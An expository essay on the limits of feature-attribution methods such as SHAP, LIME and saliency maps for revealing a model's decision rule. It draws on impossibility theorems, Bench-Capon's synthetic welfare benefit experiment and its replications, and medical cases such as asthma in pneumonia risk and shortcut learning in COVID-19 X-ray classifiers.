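The bound applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Linear means that if a model is a sum of simpler models, its attribution is the sum of theirs. The bound also assumes that the class of models is moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near the case doesn't dictate its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Finally, it assumes that the question is local, meaning that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood that the hypotheses are about.

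The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the case but have the same attribution. For example, suppose a model whose only feature is age gives an 84-year-old a score of 0.5, and someone wants to know whether the score would rise or fall if she were a few years older. Ages 80 to 88 make up 8% of the baseline.

- In model A, the score stays at 0.5 from 80 to 84 and then climbs steadily to 0.9 at 88. It averages 0.6 over these ages.
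- In model B, the score stays at 0.5 from 80 to 84 and then falls steadily to 0.1 at 88. It averages 0.4 over these ages.

If model A averages 0.274 over all the other ages and model B averages 0.291, both have an overall average of 0.3, so the 84-year-old's age scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both. With a difference of only 0.017 in the average elsewhere, the scores can match despite opposite behaviour at the point of interest. Linearity extends this to several features, since the model can be built as a sum of one-feature terms and each term adjusted in the same way.

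A test that depends only on the attribution must reject with the same probability *p* for model A and model B. The null hypothesis is false for one model and true for the other, so the test's sensitivity is at most *p* and its specificity is at most 1 − *p*.

The example also shows that a positive attribution does not mean, as readers often assume, that increasing the feature would raise the score. The attribution of +0.2 means that this applicant's age puts her above the baseline average. A higher age would raise her score further in model A but not in model B. The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and does not establish how often readers would draw the wrong conclusion about a model that was not designed to mislead them.

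### Networks trained on real data

Bilodeau and colleagues address that gap more directly in their experiments. They trained neural networks on real data, used the attributions to infer how each network responds to changes in its inputs, and compared those inferences with what the network actually did.

Turning a score into an answer requires a cut-off. Raising the cut-off makes the test reject the null hypothesis less often, which lowers its sensitivity and raises its specificity. An ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off. Random guessing produces the diagonal, and a useful test produces a curve well above it. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients often stayed close to the diagonal.

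This evidence is stronger than the theorem in one respect, because the networks came from ordinary training and nobody had adjusted them to defeat the attributions. It is also narrower, because it concerns only how a network responds near a given input, which is one part of its decision rule. A method that can't infer these local responses can hardly be relied on to infer the full rule, though its scores might still reveal something about the rule's broad shape. Results for neural networks also don't apply to every type of model, and attributions do much better on some others.

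### When an attribution does identify the rule

The clearest exception is a linear model, whose weights one can recover from its Shapley values. Together with one output, the weights fully determine the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also find that gradients answer questions about very small changes reliably. This is unsurprising, because the gradient is by definition the rate at which the output changes at the case. The difficulty is to know how small a change has to be. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider functions that are linear except for tiny, steep ripples. For instance, the function

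```
f(x) = x/100 + 0.001 · sin(1000x)
```

never strays more than 0.001 from a straight line with slope 0.01. Its gradient, however, swings between −0.99 and 1.01, so the gradient at any one point depends almost entirely on the ripple. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if there is a limit both on how steep the function can be and on how fast its slope can change. A limit on steepness alone is not enough.

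A result of Taimeskhanov and Garreau links these two exceptions. They consider methods that are complete, linear and give zero to unused features, and that change only a little when the model changes a little. For a smooth model with inputs scaled from 0 to 1, every such method gives

```
attribution = gradient × (case − baseline) + remainder
```

where the multiplication is feature by feature, and the size of the remainder is at most a constant times the number of features times the model's greatest curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so the remainder vanishes and all the methods agree. A model with a sharp pensionable age has enormous curvature at that age, so the bound permits almost any remainder.

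Prior knowledge about the form of the rule can help identify it as much as simplicity can. The woman of 84 has scores of 0.6125 for age and 0.0125 for gender. If an auditor already knows that the model uses just one pensionable age for women and one for men, these two scores are enough to recover the rule completely. They add up to 0.625, so by completeness the model accepts 37.5% of the baseline. The gender score is a quarter of the difference between the shares of women and men accepted, so that difference is 5 percentage points. The model therefore accepts 40% of women and 35% of men, which means the pensionable ages must be 60 and 65.

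The calculation is fragile, since an error of 0.005 in the gender score would shift the inferred gap between the pensionable ages by two years. More importantly, it relies on knowing that there is one threshold for each gender, which the attribution does not show. Without that knowledge, the same two numbers fit any rule that accepts 40% of women, 35% of men, and an 84-year-old of either gender.

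### Does any evidence exclude every rival?

One could object that the argument relies on too strict a standard, since no finite amount of evidence excludes every rival rule. A model that decides a million test cases correctly may still get the next one wrong. Rejecting attributions because they leave rival rules open would therefore seem to require rejecting testing too.

But the argument concerns only the rivals that matter and that the model may have learned, and it does not require certainty. It can be put in terms of probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence changes the odds between two rules by the following factor:

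```
odds after = odds before × P(evidence | rule A) / P(evidence | rule B)
```

Under either rule, the probability that the 84-year-old's exact SHAP value is 0.6 is 1, so an auditor who thought "60 or over" ten times as likely as "under 20, or 80 or over" should still think so after seeing that value. Running the model on a 70-year-old would eliminate one of the two, because they give different outputs at that age. Some rival rules will remain after any number of tests, but a further test could exclude any of them. Computing the same attribution more carefully would never exclude a rule that shares it.

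Günther and colleagues set a far lower standard than excluding every rival, and SHAP still fails to meet it for some models. They represent everything the recipient already knows as a set of functions the model might be. Learning the output for one case narrows the set to the functions that give that output, and learning the attribution narrows it again to those that also have that attribution. They call the attribution *informative* only if the second narrowing makes the set less complex.

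Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match labels assigned by coin tosses to randomly drawn inputs. If the functions consistent with an attribution can match random labels as well as the original set could, the attribution doesn't constrain what the model does with those inputs. Ruling out some functions isn't enough to make an attribution informative, because one can always rule out what they call "stupid functions". For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero everywhere except at its thresholds, so a zero gradient rules out only the trees with a threshold exactly at the input being explained.

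By this standard, SHAP is provably uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. If the features are continuous, randomly drawn inputs almost never share an exact value with the case. A deep tree can therefore put each randomly drawn input in its own tiny region, give it any output, and still produce the required SHAP values.

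The same is true of sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. This is more surprising, because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution in such a model exactly. But even if we know the exact contribution of age at 84, we may not be able to infer anything about its contribution at 70.

SHAP is informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so a large enough sample of inputs can reach every leaf. The tree's average output may then conflict with the average that the SHAP values imply.

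The negative theorem assumes that the inputs have a continuous distribution, so it does not cover the welfare benefit, where half of all applicants have the same value for gender. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative when the inputs lie on a known grid, such as whole ages and whole pounds. But an informative score may still be of little use for identifying the rule. In the count of age rules, the score excluded more than 99% of the rules but did not distinguish "60 or over" from "under 20, or 80 or over".

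### Are the counterexamples contrived?

An attribution does not help exclude a rival rule with the same attribution, even if no training procedure would produce that rule. The first age example is probably unrealistic in this way, since a model trained on plenty of 70-year-olds would be unlikely to learn to refuse them all. In that case, the training data and test results exclude the rival rule.

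A more serious objection is that realistic faults usually change the attribution. The networks in the 1993 welfare experiment used 45 as the pensionable age for women. In the example with age alone, a threshold of 45 would raise the share accepted from 40% to 55% and lower the attribution to age for the 84-year-old from 0.6 to 0.45.

Only someone who knew that the number should be 0.6 would notice the discrepancy, and an auditor has to apply the intended rule to the whole baseline to know that. Anyone who can do this can also run the model on the same cases and compare the decisions one by one, which would reveal the error at every age from 45 to 59. A reader without the intended rule sees that age has a large positive score for an 84-year-old, as one would expect for a pension under either threshold.

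The swapped pension ages are also plausible, since a single mistake in coding the data would produce them. The networks that Bilodeau and colleagues trained were not contrived either. Günther and colleagues stress that their results don't require bad faith. The attribution can be uninformative even if the provider computes it exactly and intends to help, as when developers debug their own model.

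The remaining objection is that the rules a model may have learned are fewer than the theorems allow. In their summary of the impossibility theorem, Taimeskhanov and Garreau stress that it applies when the assumptions about the model are very general. A particular network may be smoother or simpler than its class as a whole, and its attributions could then be more informative than in the worst case, but someone has to establish this for that network. Günther and colleagues propose that a developer could disclose such properties along with the attributions, or certify that an attribution changes only slowly within a stated distance of the case being explained. They prove that a gradient with such a certificate is informative for any differentiable function of limited steepness, but leave open how large the distance must be for the information to be useful in practice.

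### Many attributions instead of one

Auditors usually look at more than one case, and with enough local attributions they can tell the competing rules apart in both worked examples. For a 70-year-old, age scores 0.6 under the rule "60 or over" and −0.4 under the rule "under 20, or 80 or over". Dependence plots help auditors see such differences by plotting a feature's scores for many cases against its values.

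The objection is correct in principle. By completeness, anyone who had the SHAP values for every possible input, together with the average output, could work out the model's output everywhere. But those outputs were already used to compute the scores. In the example with one feature, each score is the output minus 0.4, so a table of scores contains no more information than a table of decisions. With more features, the scores do add information, as the sign of the gender score at 84 does, because each one also reflects the outputs for applicants who share some of the case's features. Even so, the welfare benefit has about 52 billion possible applicants, and an auditor who sees the scores of a few thousand has to assume that the rule behaves similarly for the rest.

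Günther and colleagues state that their negative results extend to any number of attributions, because a collection of uninformative attributions is also uninformative. For deep trees on continuous inputs, a thousand attributions constrain the model's average output and its outputs on inputs that share a feature value with one of the thousand cases, but leave the rest of its behavior almost entirely undetermined. They expect larger collections to help with simpler models, for example in deciding whether a model uses a discriminatory feature, but leave how many attributions that would take to future work.

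*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a positive result on the narrower question of whether a feature can be ignored if its mean absolute SHAP value is zero. The paper first gives a counterexample with two features, in which all the data lie on a ring. The output varies with the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the model at points off the ring, where there are no data, and the outputs there can be chosen so that the contributions to the feature's SHAP value cancel.

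Bhattacharjee and colleagues' remedy is to compute the scores on a larger set of cases, which contains every combination of the individual feature values. In practice, one shuffles each column of the data table separately. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout this larger set if and only if the model's output on the set does not depend on the feature. They also prove that if a feature's average score over the shuffled data is small, removing the feature would have little effect on that data. This holds for Kernel SHAP even when it approximates the true Shapley values poorly.

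Many attributions, computed on the right cases, can therefore show whether a model relies on a feature, but they may not show how it uses that feature. In the pension example, age and gender are independent, so shuffling changes nothing, and the mean absolute attribution for gender is 0.025 under both the correct and the swapped rule. The theorem correctly implies that both models use gender.

Pooling attributions is harder still if the auditor doesn't trust the party that supplies them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an outside auditor, or a group of users, who can request decisions with their explanations, pool them and check them for consistency. They find that a successful audit can take a very large number of queries, particularly when there are many features. If each explanation applies only to a very small region, few of the users'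 cases will fall into the same region, which leaves little to check the explanations against. The users then cannot rule out that the provider made the explanations up, a more basic doubt than whether the rule behind them is the right one.

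## The welfare benefit experiment

The swapped pension ages and the benefit for people under 20 are invented rules, but researchers can also use the fictional welfare benefit to study rules that networks have learned. They can generate as many cases as they like, train a network on them and test what it has learned about each condition. Trevor Bench-Capon did this in 1993. In 2021 Cor Steging, Silja Renooij and Bart Verheij repeated his experiment and compared the results with the output of SHAP and LIME.

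### High accuracy with two conditions missing

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, asked whether a neural network could learn a legal concept from decided cases alone, and whether it would then decide for acceptable reasons. He invented the welfare benefit to test this, and used a program to generate 2,400 applicants for training. Half of them met all six conditions. The other half consisted of six groups of 200, each of which failed one chosen condition and had random values for everything else. Every applicant had 12 relevant features and 52 "noise" features, which had random values and no bearing on the benefit.

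Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between the input and the output). On 2,000 new applicants, their accuracies were 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%. He then took applicants who met every condition except possibly the one on pensionable age, and varied their age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers accepted applicants of almost any age. The network with three responded to age and gender, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women differed by 15 years instead of five. When he varied distance and patient type in the same way, all three networks accepted every applicant.

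A network can ignore two conditions and still score about 99% because an applicant who fails one condition usually fails others too. Bench-Capon's calculation assumes that a random applicant fails any given condition half the time. A model that knows only the marriage condition then catches the 200 applicants who were meant to fail it, plus half of the other 1,000. Each further condition catches its own 200 and half of whatever remains:

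| Conditions known | Ineligible applicants caught, out of 1,200 | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 + 500 = 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 600 + 300 + 150 + 75 = 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 1,175 | 99.0% |

The last figure, which Bench-Capon gives as 98.95%, is very close to what his networks achieved.

He then retrained the networks on ineligible applicants who failed exactly one condition. The network with one hidden layer again scored 99.25% on the original test, but its accuracy on applicants who failed exactly one condition rose from 72.25% to 97.91%. The two versions applied different rules despite scoring the same on the original test. The retrained version still set the pensionable ages 15 years too low, at 45 and 50, though the five-year gap between them was correct.

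Bench-Capon also tried an early form of feature attribution. He trained a network in reverse, with the decision as its input and the 64 features as its outputs, and ranked the features by how far their values departed from 0.5. Marriage (0.995) and absence (0.016) came first. Two noise features ranked above gender, and distance (0.56) and patient type (0.409) did not make the top twelve. He had expected distance and patient type to rank low, because an eligible applicant can live at any distance as long as the patient type matches. A more basic problem is that he trained the reversed network on the cases themselves, so its outputs describe eligible applicants rather than how the original networks decide.

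### The replication

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software and averaged each result over 50 runs. They used the original training size of 2,400 and also 50,000, in case 2,400 was too few. In the original kind of data, which they call *type A*, ineligible applicants fail at least one condition and about four on average. In *type B* data, ineligible applicants fail exactly one.

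They also built two test sets from Bench-Capon's two plots, each with 40,000 applicants. In the age-gender set, every applicant meets conditions 2 to 6, so the right decision depends only on age and gender. In the patient-distance set, it depends only on patient type and distance. The table gives their results, in per cent, for networks with one hidden layer. The last two rows are calculations for comparison.

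| | Type A test | Type B test | Age-gender | Patient-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2,400 type A | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| Trained on 2,400 type B | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| Trained on 50,000 type A | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| Trained on 50,000 type B | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |
| Best constant answer | 50 | 50 | 57.5 | 50 |
| Statute without conditions 1 and 6 | 99.77 | 83.33 | 42.5 | 50 |

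The network trained on 50,000 type A cases made the right decision for 99.8% of ordinary applicants, the best result in its column. On the age-gender set it scored 60.22%, with results varying by about 4 points from run to run, while refusing everybody would have scored 57.5%. On the patient-distance set it scored 64.44%, which is clearly better than the 50% for a constant answer but far below what a network that had learned the condition would score. Networks with two or three hidden layers did slightly better on the age-gender set and about the same on the patient-distance set, with no score above 67% on either.

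The bottom row shows that ignoring the age and distance conditions barely lowers a model's score on the ordinary test. With the value ranges that Steging and colleagues chose, only 19% of random applicants have paid enough contributions and only 30% have low enough resources. An applicant who fails the age or distance condition therefore meets conditions 2 to 5 only 1.4% of the time. A model that applied those four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would score 99.77%, 0.03 points less than the trained network.

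The networks may have learned so little about the two conditions because ignoring either one rarely causes an error on type A training data. By the same arithmetic, a type A set of 2,400 cases contains, on average, about one applicant whom only the age condition disqualifies and one whom only the distance condition disqualifies. A set of 50,000 contains about 29 of the first kind and 22 of the second. Type B sets contain 200 of each kind at the smaller size and more than 4,000 of each at the larger.

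The networks trained on type A data did not fully learn even four of the six conditions. Both scored below 83.33% on the type B test, which is what a model would score if it learned four conditions and missed two. Rijsbosch (2021) repeated the experiment in *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis, with a dedicated test set for each condition. After training on 2,400 type A cases, his networks scored around 86% on the two yes-or-no conditions (marriage and absence) and below 80% on the other four, including 50% on distance. Their ordinary accuracy was above 98%, although they had learned none of the six conditions perfectly.

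### What SHAP and LIME showed

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij then asked whether attributions would have exposed these faults. They reasoned that if a network had learned the statute, the 12 relevant features should have high scores and the 52 noise features low ones. For each network, they averaged the SHAP values over 500 type A applicants and plotted the 20 highest-ranking features. They also examined LIME attributions for ten applicants per network, 120 in total, and found nothing that contradicted the SHAP results.

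| Training data | SHAP chart | Age-gender and patient-distance tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A | Gender and patient type not in the top 20; distance no higher than noise | 52% and 50% |
| 2,400 type B | All relevant features high except gender | 86% and 86% |
| 50,000 type A | All relevant features high except gender | 60% and 64% |
| 50,000 type B | All relevant features above the noise, including gender | 99% and 97% |

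SHAP exposed the fault in the network trained on 2,400 type A cases. Patient type was missing from the chart and distance appeared no higher than the noise features, so the network could hardly be applying condition 6. This was a success because the method had to pick out a few relevant features from 64, and a reader needed to know only which features the statute mentions to spot the fault.

With 50,000 type A training cases, the warning disappeared. Patient type and distance now had high scores, and the noise features scored lower than before. These scores correctly showed that the network used both features, which is presumably why it did better than chance on the patient-distance set. But the network combined them wrongly, and a bar chart of average score sizes does not show that. By this description, the chart matches the one for the network trained on 2,400 type B cases, which did over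 20 points better on both dedicated tests.

The low score for gender was also uninformative, because gender ranks low even for a perfect model, as the calculation for condition 1 showed. Steging and colleagues therefore think a sound rule could explain the low score, but this network had barely learned the age-gender condition.

One individual attribution did hint that the network was not applying condition 6. Steging and colleagues show the LIME and SHAP scores for the same kind of network's decision on a woman of 84 who had missed one contribution, had £1,569 and lived 74 miles from the hospital where her spouse was an out-patient. The network correctly accepted her, and gender, patient type and distance all had low scores. Gender should score low here, because it does not affect eligibility at 84. But under the statute she would lose the benefit if her spouse became an in-patient or if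 she moved to within 50 miles of the hospital, so a model that applied condition 6 should give patient type and distance some credit.

To notice this, a reader would have to work out which features should matter for this applicant. Both features scored high on average across 500 applicants, which would have reassured the reader. Steging and colleagues explain that the scores are low because the condition is difficult to learn, which they knew from the dedicated tests.

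### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment shows that a network can learn a rule other than the intended one without anyone designing it to. Ordinary training on a large, error-free data set produced a network that used the right features and ignored the noise but applied the wrong rule.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what SHAP can do in general. Steging and colleagues drew their general conclusions from averaged bar charts, which discard the most useful information for this problem. A dependence plot for distance, with in-patients and out-patients in different colours, might well have shown that the network had not learned the reversal at 50 miles. Computing SHAP values on the dedicated test sets, where condition 6 alone decides the outcome, might also have helped. Ten LIME cases per network are too few to estimate reliably how often LIME would reveal the fault.

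Someone would still have to suspect that distance and patient type interact before making such a plot. Bench-Capon had the same problem with gender. He could not tell from his networks' weights that gender mattered more than some of the noise features, and he found its effect only because he knew that it should change the pensionable age. Someone who knows which two features interact can vary them and look at the decisions directly, as he did.

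The researchers also read the charts after they had seen the test results. This strengthens the evidence from the missed fault, because even people who knew about the fault could not find it in the chart for the larger network. But it weakens the evidence from the successful case, because someone without the test results might have excused the low scores for distance and patient type, just as one can excuse the low score for gender.

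The dedicated tests also have gaps. The age-gender set uses only ages that are multiples of five, and 60 is the only one at which men and women should get different decisions. A model that set the pensionable age at 65 for everyone would misclassify only 60-year-old women and score 97.5%, so the best network's 98.51% is only slight evidence that it handles gender correctly. Steging and colleagues provide better evidence by plotting the average output against age. For networks with three hidden layers trained on 50,000 type B cases, the average output changed at 60 for women and 65 for men.

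### Repairing the rule

Once a dedicated test has shown which condition a network has missed, the developer can add training cases that depend on that condition. Type B data include such cases for all six conditions. At the smaller training size, switching from type A to type B raised the scores on both dedicated sets by about 35 points. More data alone helped much less, and 50,000 type A cases produced a worse rule than 2,400 type B cases.

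The repair lowered accuracy on type A applicants from 98.97% to 96.13% with 2,400 cases and from 99.80% to 99.64% with 50,000. At both sizes, a developer who chose between the two networks by this measure would have picked the one with the worse rule.

A simplified version of the benefit helps explain the failure. Steging and colleagues removed the noise features and every condition except those on age and distance, and trained networks on 50,000 cases. Even with type A data, a network with two hidden layers scored 99.88% on the age-gender set and 98.14% on the patient-distance set. Networks of this size can therefore learn both conditions. In the full version, the four other conditions accounted for nearly all the refusals, which left the networks little data from which to learn these two.

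Type B data are available only to someone who already knows the conditions. Bench-Capon saw this as a serious drawback, because the attraction of neural networks was that they might learn a legal concept without an expert to analyse it. Without knowing the conditions, nobody can tell whether the training data resemble type A or type B.

### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues also tried the method on a real statute. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code determine when a person must repair damage they have caused. The researchers express the rule with ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and there is a duty to repair in 112 of them. Two of the requirements are unlawfulness and *imputability*, which means that the act must result from the person's fault or from a cause for which they are answerable by law or common opinion.

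Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which included practically every possible case, learned the rule perfectly or almost perfectly. The informative networks were trained on only 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possible ones. They scored 98.2% to 99.0% on the ordinary test, 92.8% to 95.7% on a dedicated set for unlawfulness, and 91.2% to 94.4% on one for imputability.

These last figures are less impressive than they look, because the condition is met in 112 of the 128 cases in the imputability set. A model that always predicted a duty to repair would score 87.5%. Only the 16 cases without any ground for imputability can show whether a network has learned the condition.

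Steging and colleagues report that the network with three hidden layers had a mean output of 0.875 on those 16 cases, where it should have been 0. They conclude that it wrongly found the act imputable in 87.5% of them. This error rate does not quite fit their reported accuracy of 91.45%. If the network decided all 112 other cases correctly, as its mean output of 1 there implies, its accuracy would be 89.1%. A mean output is not the same as a share of errors, because single outputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, even the most favourable spread of outputs would give an accuracy of only 90.6%.

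The figures for unlawfulness also disagree, but in the other direction. A mean output of 0.018 on the negative cases would imply an accuracy of at least 98.8%, but the reported accuracy is 92.96%. It is unclear which numbers are wrong. Taken alone, the accuracies imply that the networks with one, two and three hidden layers got about 70%, 45% and 68% of the 16 cases wrong, respectively. This still supports the finding that high ordinary accuracy concealed a poorly learned condition, but Steging and colleagues' description of the condition as "largely ignored" is too strong for the network with two hidden layers.

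The names of the two conditions also appear to be swapped in the published formulas. The swap is visible in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, where Steging, Renooij and colleagues print the statute beside the formulas. The test set sizes match the statute, so the accuracies are probably listed under the correct conditions.

The failure probably has the same cause as for the welfare benefit. A training set of 500 cases has 250 without a duty to repair, and on average only about four of these fail on imputability alone. About 15 fail on unlawfulness alone, and the networks learned that condition better.

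### Fair trials, and who the applicants are

In 2023 the same researchers, Steging, Renooij and Verheij, studied a larger legal rule in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*. They generated artificial cases from legal experts' model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Each case has 32 yes-or-no features, and the outcome depends on five issues. They measured performance with a correlation coefficient on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A network trained on 5,000 cases scored 99.49 on the ordinary test, but 93.09 and 94.94 on dedicated sets for the two most complex issues. After training on cases in which at most one issue failed, those two scores rose to 98.34 and 99.08, and the ordinary score also rose slightly.

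SHAP showed that the original network used all 32 features. That was correct, but it did not reveal how well the network had learned each issue. The faults here were much smaller than in the welfare experiment, so the gap between ordinary and dedicated tests varies from one rule to another. The repair still worked when training data were scarce, some facts were missing, or up to about 30% of the facts were wrong.

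All these data are synthetic. This helps with the basic question, because without a known rule nobody could have said that the networks were wrong. But it leaves open how often the problem occurs in practice, which depends on how real claimants fail the conditions. Steging and colleagues consider type A data more realistic, since the experimenter controls little of the distribution. Bench-Capon leaned towards the opposite view, arguing that people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so real claimants who are refused would often fail just one or two conditions, and narrowly. He did not think this argument conclusive, because it assumes that claimants know the conditions.

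If Bench-Capon is right, a network would learn the conditions better from real data than from type A data, and an ordinary test on real claimants would reveal more of its faults. The greatest danger would then be training a network on one population and using it to make decisions about another. A network trained on type A applicants would be wrong about roughly one in five applicants in a type B population, despite scoring 99.8% in testing.

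The networks had at most 37 hidden units, so the results may not carry over to much larger models. The fault also occurs outside neural networks. Steging and colleagues recount that in 2003 a program for learning legal rules reached high accuracy on the original welfare data with a rule set that left out the contributions. That omission was easy to see because the program's output was a list of rules that anybody could read.

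There is less independent confirmation than the number of papers suggests, because Rijsbosch wrote his thesis under Steging's supervision and the later extensions come from the same group. Steging and colleagues also concede that when the full rule is available, as it was in their experiments, a program that applied it directly would be more accurate than the network and easier to explain. Dedicated tests are more useful where experts can state some of the conditions but not the whole rule.

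## Medical and legal classifiers

Doctors and judges can usually state only part of the rule they apply. A radiologist can explain that pneumonia tends to appear as a cloudy area in the lung and that the letter marking the patient's left or right side is irrelevant, but she can't write down a function that turns pixels into diagnoses. A reader can therefore check an attribution only against the part of the rule that experts can state.

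### Where a model looks and what it does there

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a saliency map can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores, but not how it uses the rest. Her example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two attention maps, one showing the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. A map that would look the same for a wrong label gives no reason to believe the right one. Rudin adds that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label, so readers usually cannot compare it with the others.

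One photograph doesn't show how common this is. A method that computes a separate signed map for each class may well distinguish the husky from the flute, but the maps would still mark only places in the image.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a medical version of the argument in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They discuss a heat map for a network that has detected pneumonia in a chest X-ray. The hottest area lies over a plausible part of the lung, but it contains a cloudy patch, part of the outline of the heart, blood vessels, and any texture the X-ray machine left in the image. The network may have used any of these, and the map can't show which. Clinicians have to decide for themselves, and they may assume that the network used the same features they would have.

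An image classifier's features are pixels, but cloudiness, shape and texture are patterns across many pixels, so a score for each pixel does not identify the pattern. The same problem arises with signals. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a 2026 review, warns that a heat map may highlight a segment of a heart tracing without proving that the algorithm bases its output on known heart disease.

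Feature attribution is least able to verify a model's decision rule when doctors have no rule of their own. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians examined heat maps for a model that infers a patient's sex from a heart tracing, which doctors don't know how to do. They found no meaningful waveform that the model consistently reacted to. Earlier work had suggested that one downward slope in the tracing was important, but the maps did not consistently highlight it.

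Rudin also argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be partly wrong, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. This argument holds for explanations that imitate a model, such as a small decision tree fitted to a network's outputs, but it holds less well for Shapley values, which can be exactly right while describing only one aspect of the model. The husky example is a stronger objection to attributions, because it would still be a problem if every score were correct.

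### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The area under the curve is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk.

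Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a model trained on patient data learned that asthmatics with pneumonia were less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent these asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate to below that of other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld that treatment from them. The researchers suspected that their neural networks had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed, so they decided against using the networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to the data, in which a doctor could see the asthma effect and remove it.

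Here the model uses a relevant input in a dangerous direction. Whether an attribution would expose the error depends on how it is presented. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma. One model, which adds up the effects of its features, subtracts 0.5 from the risk score of anyone with asthma, while a second model adds 0.5.

| | Asthma lowers the score | Asthma raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, patient with asthma | −0.45 | +0.45 |
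| SHAP value, patient without asthma | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.09 | 0.09 |

As with the swapped pension ages, a bar chart of mean absolute values would be identical for the two models. A doctor who saw asthma on it would probably approve, since asthma does matter in pneumonia. But any doctor who knew which way asthma should count could see the problem from the signed score for a single asthmatic patient, even without knowing the rest of the rule or the right size of the effect.

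In one respect, an attribution would do better here than a test. The welfare networks gave answers that were wrong under the statute, so test cases could expose them. The pneumonia models, however, correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals were giving at the time. Held-out patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma effect, and so would a test set made up entirely of asthmatics, because the recorded deaths already reflected intensive care. The mistake was using these predictions to decide who needed care, and recognizing it required knowledge of asthma or hospital practice that was not in the data.

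### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks had learned.

The positive cases in the training data were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which other researchers had collected from scientific publications and websites. The negative cases were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. For comparison, DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second data set from one region of Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images.

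An ordinary test gave the first evidence of a fault. Networks trained on the first data set did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first set, even though the positive and negative Spanish cases came from the same region.

The researchers tested two less worrying explanations for the drop. One was that large networks are especially prone to learning irrelevant cues, but simpler models lost as much performance. The other was that the two data sets defined the disease differently. Published X-rays are likely to show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

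DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps to look for the cause. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the sources, and arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the positive images. The maps also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers attribute the highlighting of these last three regions to differences in how patients stood and from which side the X-ray was taken.

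To confirm these suspicions, they edited the images. Swapping in a marker more common in positive cases raised an X-ray's predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. These swaps changed the odds significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds.

Attribution helped find a fault that nobody had planted, but the maps were not sufficient on their own. The external test had shown that something was wrong, the maps narrowed down where to look, and the edits proved that the networks relied on the markers.

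The maps also sometimes highlighted the lungs, but these highlights were much less informative. DeGrave and colleagues say only that they may reflect genuine signs of disease. The researchers learned more by training a generative network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed markers and borders. Their classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class. Because the lungs and the markers changed together, this result does not show how much the cloudiness contributed.

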